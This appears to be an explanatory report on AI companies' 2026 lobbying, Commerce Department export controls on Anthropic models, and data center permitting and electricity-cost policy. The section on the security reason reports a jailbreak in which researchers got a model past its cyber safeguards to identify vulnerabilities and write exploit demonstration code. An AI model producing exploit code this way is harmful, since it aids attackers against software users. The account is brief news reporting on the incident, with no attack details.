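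The company listed its lobbying issues under three subjects: the computer industry, science and technology, and defense. The first two lists contain the same 16 entries, and the defense list repeats 11 of them. Only two of the 16 clearly relate to the dispute.

| Link to the dispute | Entries |
|---|---|
| Clear | AI procurement, including "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy"; the 2027 defense authorization and spending bills, including "DOW acceptable use policy" |
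| Possible | AI reliability, infrastructure and national security; AI and national security |
| None apparent | Export controls (three entries); energy infrastructure; "Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting"; AI legislation and standards; the KIDS Act; health care; user wellbeing; workforce and economy; the Economy of the Future Commission Act; the 2027 federal budget |

The words "supply chain" have different meanings in the two entries where they appear. In the entry that also mentions interconnection and permitting, they probably refer to data center equipment, so a keyword search would overstate how much of the report concerns the Pentagon.

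The entry on the defense bills is the more revealing of the two clear matches because Congress uses the annual defense authorization bill to set rules for the department, and could use it to limit or endorse the "all lawful uses" demand. Anthropic was therefore lobbying lawmakers over the dispute as well as fighting it in court, although the report does not include the wording Anthropic wanted.

For all three subjects, the report lists contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House Office, but not with the Defense Department. Yet Amodei had spent months negotiating with Michael and had met Hegseth in person. The report probably omits these talks because the form covers only contacts made by a company's listed lobbyists. Neither Amodei nor Sarah Heck, the head of policy who joined him at the February meeting, is on the list.

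### The new lobbyists

The report names seven in-house lobbyists. Mary Croghan, Leah Harrelson Graham, Jared Powell and Brian Peters were already lobbying for the company. The other three were new, so the form gives their former government posts:

- Anthony Cimino worked for the House Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012.
- Benjamin Merkel worked for the Democratic senator Patty Murray for about 12 years, rising from staff assistant to legislative director. He was then President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025.
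- Justin Maturo was a special assistant at the Defense Department from May 2024 to January 2025. Before and after that, he worked for House Democrats, most recently as deputy chief of staff to Derek Tran until January 2026.

Maturo had worked at the Pentagon, but under Biden. He left Congress while the contract talks were still going on, so Anthropic may well have hired him before the break with the Pentagon. Merkel's and Maturo's experience was more useful for reaching Democrats in Congress than for repairing relations with an administration that had called Anthropic a "radical left" company.

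### The quarter's totals

OpenAI's lobbying spending also set a record. *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) put it at $1 million, and *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, Fortune, 2026) gave the more exact figure of $1.02 million. The table's year-earlier figures for Meta and Alphabet are approximations calculated from the changes Munis reports.

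| | January to March 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | about $8.0 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | – |
| Alphabet, including Google | $4.13 million | about $3.7 million |
| Google alone | $2.9 million | – |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $360,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $560,000 |
| Data Center Coalition (trade group) | $420,000 | $123,000 |

Nvidia and AMD kept their spending close to the previous year's level, according to Axios.

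Issue One counted $20 million in federal lobbying spending by 11 companies and their trade associations, or about $226,000 a day. Meta accounted for more than a third of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for about an eighth. Six of the companies had 307 lobbyists between them, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

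Issue One presents the spending as damage control after technology companies lost court cases in Los Angeles and New Mexico over harm to children. That may be true of some of Meta's lobbying, but Meta spent less than it had a year earlier, and the cases do not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spent more.

### What the timing supports

Anthropic spent $1.2 million more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025. About two fifths of that increase came by the last quarter of 2025, when the company spent $840,000 and the dispute was still a private negotiation.

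The other $720,000 came in the quarter of the public break, and the dispute probably accounts for some of it, since the report has entries on procurement and acceptable use. But Trump's order came on February 27, with less than five weeks of the quarter left. Anthropic was also paying three new in-house lobbyists, and the two outside firms it had hired in November and December now worked for it the full quarter.

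OpenAI is a rough comparison, because it announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon around the time of Anthropic's break. Its lobbying spending still rose by about 15 percent from the previous quarter. If Anthropic's spending had risen at the same rate, it would have been about $960,000. Anthropic spent roughly $600,000 more than that, but the difference includes everything particular to the company, such as its new staff and firms, and the form does not divide spending by issue to show how much went to the dispute.

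## April to July 2026: export controls and the reports of record spending

On Friday, June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that placed export controls on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for every customer that night. The controls ended 18 days later, on June 30, the last day of a quarter in which Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying than in any previous quarter.

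### The June 12 letter

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.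 The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers choose whether to have the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A White House official later told Axios that the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Commerce therefore relied on older export law.

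### Was it an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a license for something. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, found problems with both provisions that Lutnick cited.

One regulation covers exports for military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and did not identify a military use. A second authority, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that a person who reads a chatbot's answer to their question has received an export.

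For foreigners inside the United States, the government would need to show a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. Someone using Fable never sees its parameters or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. But the rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The government's case was stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the parameters directly.

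A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Five days earlier, Rep. Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues had raised some of the same points in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The group, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the law prescribes for emerging technology.

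Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review. He said "is informed" letters did not need the sign-off from other departments that license applications require, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony did not settle whether Commerce had to give public notice before using its powers over emerging technology.

### The security reason

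Lutnick gave no reason for the controls in his letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full cyber abilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an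 interest in playing down the flaw, but its claim, unlike the officials', is specific enough for outsiders to check.

At the hearing, Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

Anthropic's conduct may also have mattered. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and told Fox Business that it had dismissed the first warnings. The official also said the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials first asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem. Both versions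 come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. If the official's version is right, closer relations with the administration might have spared Anthropic the controls, which would be a good reason to spend more on lobbying.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. It still complied with the directive and began negotiating. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the two sides held frequent virtual meetings.

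On June 26 Lutnick let the organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

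By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both the new ones and those in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

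Anthropic also made promises about future models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic itself promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for joint research. Such cooperation was voluntary under the executive order. Anthropic had done some of it for nearly two years, but offered to do more while its main new product was off the market.

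### The delay to OpenAI's model

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

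Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after more testing and meetings with officials.

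The administration gave inconsistent accounts of its role. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A week later, the White House official told Axios that OpenAI had needed no approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Kessler then told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. After June 12, a developer had reason to treat a government request almost as an order.

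Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Financial Times that the government was issuing even its written policy as letters to individual companies instead of rules for all. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, made the same complaint. Companies benefit from such a system if they have people in Washington who can reach the right official quickly.

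### What was new in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic signed its lobbying report for April to June on the evening of July 20. The report never mentions Fable, Mythos or the June 12 letter. It does show a wider range of lobbying than the first-quarter report:

- **Subjects.** The number rose from three to seven. Health, consumer safety, energy and labor joined the computer industry, science and defense.
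- **Entries.** The longest list of specific issues grew from 16 entries to 25. The additions include two Senate bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act.
- **Government bodies.** The Commerce and Treasury Departments joined the House, the Senate and the White House Office. The Defense Department was still absent.

The seven in-house lobbyists were the same as in the first quarter. The entry on the annual defense bill mentions renewal of the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic in February. Another entry names the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, although the administration had rescinded it in May 2025. The rule would have created an export control category for model parameters, so it still mattered to the company, whose models Commerce had just restricted by other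 means.

Anthropic had never listed the Treasury before, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper connected the listing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in late July renewed a threat to sanction Chinese AI labs that he accused of distillation, or training their systems on the outputs of American models. Anthropic lobbied on distillation, which appears in three of the 25 entries, but Bessent renewed his threat after the quarter had ended.

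The June executive order is a better-documented explanation. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, and it named the Treasury among the agencies involved. The work would therefore have begun in late April, well before the export controls. Officials also told Fox Business that Commerce was involving the Treasury in the controls because it understood computing power and markets. The form lists the Treasury under three broad subjects without linking it to any one issue, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

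OpenAI's filing is less informative. It lists copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios, in nearly the same words as its report for the end of 2025. Those subjects do not indicate that the government had just delayed the company's most important release of the year.

### Which companies set records

CNBC reported the second-quarter totals on July 21, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) repeated them the next day. On July 27, Michael Taffe wrote in the Financial Times article *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (2026) that "America's leading AI companies" had spent record sums. This is true of two of the companies in the table.

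| | April to June 2026 | Change from January to March | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | down 15% | No |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | about level | No |
| Google | $3.57 million | up 25% | Level with its highest quarter since 2020 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | up 13% | Level with its highest quarter since 2020 |
| Oracle | $2 million | – | – |
| **Anthropic** | **$1.97 million** | **up 26%** | **Yes** |
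| Nvidia | $1.25 million | – | No |
| **OpenAI** | **$1.2 million** | **up 18%** | **Yes** |

Taffe claimed only that Google and Microsoft had spent "as much as in any quarter since 2020", not that they had set all-time records. The starting year makes a big difference for Google, which averaged $5.3 million a quarter in 2018, when its totals still included executives' time. Over the half-year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Taffe's article.

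The Next Web put the combined lobbying spending of the "Magnificent Seven", a nickname for seven giant technology stocks, at $21.25 million, almost exactly the same as in the first quarter. Quartz (2026) gave the same total for only five of them (Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), but those five companies' figures add up to $17.86 million. Apple and Tesla, the other two, spent the remaining $3.39 million.

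The Next Web's headline is true of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which spent $3.17 million. Only Anthropic outspent Nvidia on its own, while OpenAI fell $50,000 short. The headline's "now" is also doubtful, because Anthropic had probably passed Nvidia in the first quarter, when Anthropic spent $1.56 million and Nvidia spent close to the $940,000 it had reported a year earlier. Nvidia is easy to overtake because it spends little on lobbying for its size, but Anthropic's total was slightly higher than even Nvidia's highest quarterly total, the $1.9 million it reported for July to September 2025.

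### Growth over the half-year

The growth of the two AI developers is easier to see over six months.

| January to June | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.18 million | $2.22 million | 88% |
| Anthropic | $1.28 million | $3.53 million | 176% |

Taffe fairly describes OpenAI's spending as having "nearly doubled" and Anthropic's as having "nearly tripled." Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it reported $3.13 million. Its growth rate partly reflects a very low starting point, though. Its first-quarter spending was more than four times the year-earlier figure, while its second-quarter spending slightly more than doubled from a much higher year-earlier figure.

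PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, which relayed Taffe's article, compared OpenAI's half-year lobbying spending with "the same period in 2022". That must be a mistake for 2025, because OpenAI had no federal lobbyists in 2022 and therefore no spending that could have doubled.

The subheading of Issue One's analysis of the July filings wrongly states that large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million "between April and June". The text gives the period as January to June, which fits the title's figure of "more than $230,000" a day. The total works out to about $231,000 a day over six months, compared with about $459,000 over three.

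The group's spending rose by about $3.7 million, or 10 percent, from the first half of 2025, according to Issue One. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.29 million more than a year earlier, equal to almost 90 percent of that rise. Increases and cuts among the other members nearly canceled out.

The number of lobbyists followed a different pattern, rising at six of the companies from 307 in the first quarter to 324 in the second, according to Issue One. Alphabet's count rose from 88 to 111.

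### What the Financial Times reported about model parameters

Taffe's article listed three things that the companies wanted to influence: the release of new models, the construction and power supply of data centers, and rules about model parameters. PYMNTS described the last of these as rules about whether a model's parameters become "available to the public", which is easy to misread. The Arabic version of Taffe's article (2026), in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, refers more clearly to rules that decide whether developers must release the parameters as open source.

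An open release would let anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model. A duty to disclose would require much less, since a company might meet it by giving a regulator confidential access or by publishing facts about the model. Versions of the story in other languages, such as the one on the Slovak news site teraz.sk, can easily blur this difference. The article does not name a bill that would force developers to publish parameters. It attributes its list of issues to the disclosures and to lobbyists involved in the debates. The lobbyists are the more likely source of the item on open parameters, because it appears neither in the 25 entries in Anthropic's filing nor among the subjects that Axios listed for OpenAI.

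### Why the two developers lobbied on different things

The July reports offered several reasons for the growth in spending. The Next Web pointed to the November elections and to the two developers' plans to sell shares to the public. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies wanted government support as well as lighter rules.

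Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said Anthropic and OpenAI were spending to reduce different risks. He said Anthropic focused its spending on export controls and safety standards, which made sense to him because its models "went dark in June". In his view, Anthropic had learned how much one agency's decision could hurt it and was now factoring that into its Washington strategy. He saw OpenAI's spending as weighted toward copyright, energy and data center infrastructure.

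The filings partly support Hoefer's account of where the money went. Six of Anthropic's 25 entries mention export controls or distillation, while OpenAI lists copyright and infrastructure. But Anthropic also lobbied on energy, and OpenAI on cybersecurity. Neither form divides the spending by issue, so his account is an informed judgment by someone in the business.

His point about June fits the timing less well. Anthropic was already lobbying on export controls in 2025, when the issue was chips and Commerce had placed no controls on Anthropic's models. The June 12 letter arrived with 18 days left in the quarter, so it can explain only part of the $410,000 increase in Anthropic's spending from the first quarter. OpenAI's spending also rose, by $180,000, although the government did not ask it to limit GPT-5.6 until late June. If Anthropic did change its strategy because of the export controls,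 most of the cost would appear in its July to September report.

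## What the companies sought on data centers and electricity

OpenAI's lobbying reports list "infrastructure", and Anthropic's list AI energy infrastructure, interconnection (joining the electricity grid) and permitting. More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups lobbied on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026). Electric utilities were among the most active. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on lobbying of all kinds that quarter and Southern Company spent $3.2 million, each more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent combined.

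### Who decides what

A large data center needs more from the federal government than an office on private land does, mostly because of the electricity it uses. It may require a new power plant, a gas pipeline to supply the plant, and high-voltage lines, each of which can need federal approval.

| Matter | Federal decisions | State and local decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Clean Water Act permits; reviews of effects on protected species and historic places; use of federal land | Zoning, building permits, bans and pauses |
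| Power lines | Charges for interstate transmission; approval of some interstate lines | Approval of most lines |
| Joining the grid | Terms of interstate transmission service | Service from the local utility |
| Electricity bills | Wholesale power prices | Retail rates, including special rates for very large users |
| Taxes | Federal taxes | Sales and property tax exemptions |

Many data center projects depend on state decisions, which federal lobbying cannot directly change. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, therefore lobbies both federal and state governments. Hendrix (2025), in *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics*, found the group active in at least ten states. In Georgia, it urged the governor to veto a bill that would have halted tax incentives for data centers, and he did.

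### The Data Center Coalition's spending

The Coalition was founded in 2019, and its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It spent $420,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

The growth was less steady than the comparison suggests. The Coalition's registration as a lobbying employer took effect on January 1, 2025, so the $123,000 appears to cover its first quarter of in-house lobbying. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, reports $125,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and $360,000 for the third. Most of the increase therefore came in the summer of 2025, before the Energy Department asked federal regulators to act on data centers and before Congress took up the main bills of 2026.

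Axios described the $420,000 as the Coalition's highest quarterly spending ever, but Spotlight PA (2026) had reported in January that the group spent more than $500,000 "last quarter". The higher figure may count outside firms' fees twice. By either figure, the Coalition spends little compared with members such as Amazon and Meta, though those companies lobby on many subjects besides data centers.

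### Permits

In 2025, the Coalition submitted a comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Hendrix, the Coalition asked for "comprehensive permitting reform", limits on court review of permits, and a "Nationwide Permit for Data Centers" under the Clean Water Act. A nationwide permit is a standing approval for a category of work, so a developer who meets its conditions can avoid applying for an individual permit. When the plan came out that July, the Coalition's president, Josh Levi, said he was pleased that it included many of the group's recommendations.

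An administration can speed up its own reviews, but only Congress can change the laws that require them. The House passed a permitting bill in 2025, and senators from both parties announced a broader deal on September 30, 2026, according to ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (2026). The deal became H.R. 2347, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House agreed on December 1, and President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

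The law limits how long lawsuits over projects can last. It also narrows and shortens reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews. Geman (2026) explains in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that the law also makes it harder for an administration to revoke a permit it has issued and gives the federal government more say over where certain interstate power lines go.

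This is close to the first two of the Coalition's three requests. But many others wanted the same thing. Geman says the bill's supporters included renewable energy developers, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Data centers gave lawmakers a reason to act, since rising demand for electricity was the main argument for building faster. It is harder to say how much data center lobbyists added to that.

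Jen Duggan, who runs the Environmental Integrity Project, called the bill "a gift to some of the biggest polluters in America". According to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), she and other critics expected more gas plants for data centers and more pollution, and objected that a lame-duck Congress was rushing the bill through without public hearings. Several tribal groups also opposed it. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the final vote to seek amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, but did not get the ban.

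The bill divided Democrats in both chambers. Fifteen voted for it in the Senate, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Some opponents wanted to wait until January, when Democrats would control Congress and could write a bill more favorable to wind and solar power. Supporters on the left answered that Trump would not sign a much different version.

### Connecting to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity. For decades it has had detailed rules for connecting power plants to the grid, but no equivalent national rules for connecting customers, because states and local utilities mostly handled those connections. That arrangement came under strain when individual customers began asking for as much electricity as a city uses.

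On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* lists the questions the proposal raised: whether a data center that agrees to cut its electricity use when the grid is short of power should get a faster review, perhaps within 60 days; whether it should pay the full cost of the upgrades it needs; and whether it should get that money back over time.

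On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six separate orders to regional grid operators, the organizations that run the high-voltage grid across much of the country, instead of writing a national rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that this stopped short of what the administration wanted. But separate orders had a practical advantage. The law firm Willkie, in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), compared them with earlier proceedings that changed terms one company at a time and gave opponents less to litigate than a national rule would.

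The most important order went to PJM Interconnection, whose territory stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the country. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), docket EL26-67, FERC found that PJM's existing terms appeared to be unjust and unreasonable. It gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend those terms or explain how they would change them. The order covers four subjects:

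- how a utility or other buyer applies for transmission service on behalf of a large user, and how PJM studies the request;
- disclosure of what the necessary upgrades cost, and a standard contract for recovering that cost, so that it does not shift to other customers;
- new kinds of service for users willing to limit their consumption at certain times;
- terms for power plants that serve a large user nearby.

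FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts instead of Wright's 20, which would leave smaller data centers outside the new terms. It also protected companies that made deals early by telling PJM to avoid disrupting agreements that developers had already signed or nearly finished.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let the grid operator curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

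PJM responded on November 16 with a proposal to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible use, rules for bringing new generation and clearer upgrade costs, according to Howland (*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Patel (*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026) counted five operators with proposals before FERC. The proposals were still awaiting decisions at the start of December.

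Utilities told FERC in the proceeding how fast demand was growing. AES Ohio forecast 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. Exelon reported that data center demand in its Chicago-area territory had grown 27 percent a year, and that its forecast of extra demand by 2040 had risen by 6 gigawatts in one year, to 11 gigawatts. FERC has reason to check such forecasts because they support the case for building more lines, on which utilities earn a return.

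Lobbying reports show much less about what the AI developers wanted from FERC. Anthropic listed interconnection in the first quarter of 2026, but neither of its reports for the first half of the year lists FERC as a body it contacted. Its lobbyists may have been asking lawmakers to press the regulator. The Lobbying Disclosure Act also exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, so a company can argue its case in a FERC docket without reporting those comments as lobbying contacts.

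### Who pays for an upgrade

Suppose a utility has to spend $100 million on a line and a substation to serve one new data center. The data center will account for 10 percent of the electricity use on the system, and all other customers for 90 percent. The utility recovers the money in equal parts over ten years. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest.)

Under a shared-cost rule, all customers pay in proportion to their use. The data center pays $10 million over the decade and the other customers pay $90 million, although nobody would have built the line without the data center. Under a direct-payment rule, the data center pays the whole $100 million upfront.

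The third column below adds the refunds mentioned in Wright's proposal. In this case, the data center pays at the start but gets back $10 million a year as credits on its bills. All customers, including the data center, fund those credits in proportion to their use. The credits stop if the data center closes.

| | Shared cost | Direct payment, no refund | Direct payment, refunded over ten years |
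|---|---|---|---|
| **Data center runs for ten years** | | | |
| Data center pays | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Other customers pay | $90 million | $0 | $90 million |
| **Data center closes after three years** | | | |
| Data center pays | $3 million | $100 million | $73 million |
| Other customers pay | $97 million | $0 | $27 million |

With full refunds, a successful data center ends up paying no more than under the shared-cost rule. Other customers still get some benefit, because the data center lent the money for the line and took on most of the risk of failure. A company can therefore support "paying the full cost" of an upgrade and still expect to get most of it back, so whether a promise to pay protects households depends on the refund terms.

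A 2025 dispute in Ohio centered on the risk of closure. Regulators there adopted a proposal that put more of the upfront cost on data centers. Bill Michael of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, told Hendrix the question was whether ordinary Ohioans or trillion-dollar technology companies should bear the risk "if it didn't pan out". The Coalition opposed treating data centers differently from other users, and Levi warned of "an unprecedented level of regulatory uncertainty".

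The industry has accepted similar terms elsewhere. In Indiana, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Coalition, a trade group, joined a settlement with a utility, the state's consumer advocate and the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group. Ben Inskeep, who took part for the Citizens Action Coalition, said Google and Amazon each filed their own testimony and the trade group brought its own experts. He still thought local groups had unusual leverage because data centers were moving into places with no established terms.

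### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In Congress, the cost dispute centered on H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, from Republican Gabe Evans and Democrat Kathy Castor. It would direct states to consider a standard requiring large users to pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. States would have to start within a year and finish within two, but could reject the standard.

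Microsoft, Google and the Data Center Coalition endorsed the first version of the bill, which covered any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed it to only data centers before the committee approved it 52 to 0 on July 21. Steelmakers, which also use a lot of power, then welcomed the bill, while the Coalition turned against it. Levi argued that the change would "single out the data center industry" and leave the public exposed to costs from other growing industries (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Microsoft and Google had not publicly changed their positions at that point.

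Levi's argument is sound in principle, because a new line costs the same whether it serves a steel mill or a data center. It is less persuasive as a prediction, because data centers account for nearly all of the growth in PJM's forecast.

The House passed the narrower bill 417 to 3 on September 16, despite the Coalition's objection. Two weeks later it got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Schumer called it "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a mandatory rule, while the Republican leader, John Thune, accused them of denying his party a win before the election, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

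Neutral observers also expected little from the bill. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, expected its direct effect to be limited (Roll Call, 2026, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*).

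Tougher bills made less progress. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, proposed requiring large electricity users to pay for the grid infrastructure they need, in return for reliable service. The GRID Act (S. 3852), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make new data centers build their own power supply. Cama counted more than a dozen second-quarter lobbying reports that mentioned the act.

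The December permitting law settled part of the question. According to EconoTimes, it requires certain "computational-load" customers to pay the transmission costs that a utility incurs for them. This appears narrower than the Ratepayer Protection Act, which also covered new power plants, but it is mandatory. It also applies specifically to computing, an approach the Coalition had opposed in July. The law gave the industry faster permits but not its preferred wording on costs. Hawley, who had wanted stricter terms for data centers, was one of two Republican senators to vote against it.

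### The pledge

The companies' main public response to concerns about electricity bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative in which they promise to pay for all the grid and generation upgrades their data centers need. More than 300 utilities, electric cooperatives, large cloud companies and others had signed it by September 2026.

The pledge is not binding. What a data center pays also depends on the rates its utility charges and state regulators approve, so a company's promise matters most where the company supports strict terms in the state proceeding. Heinrich objected similarly to the House bill, which would have written parts of the pledge into law, calling the bill "basically a voluntary structure" (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee,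 called the bill "imperfect" but voted for it.

### Proposals to pause construction

Some opponents do not think better cost rules are enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) for a national moratorium on new data centers. Pallone said he supported the idea, but the leaders of both parties had not endorsed it by late July. Neither bill had become law by December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

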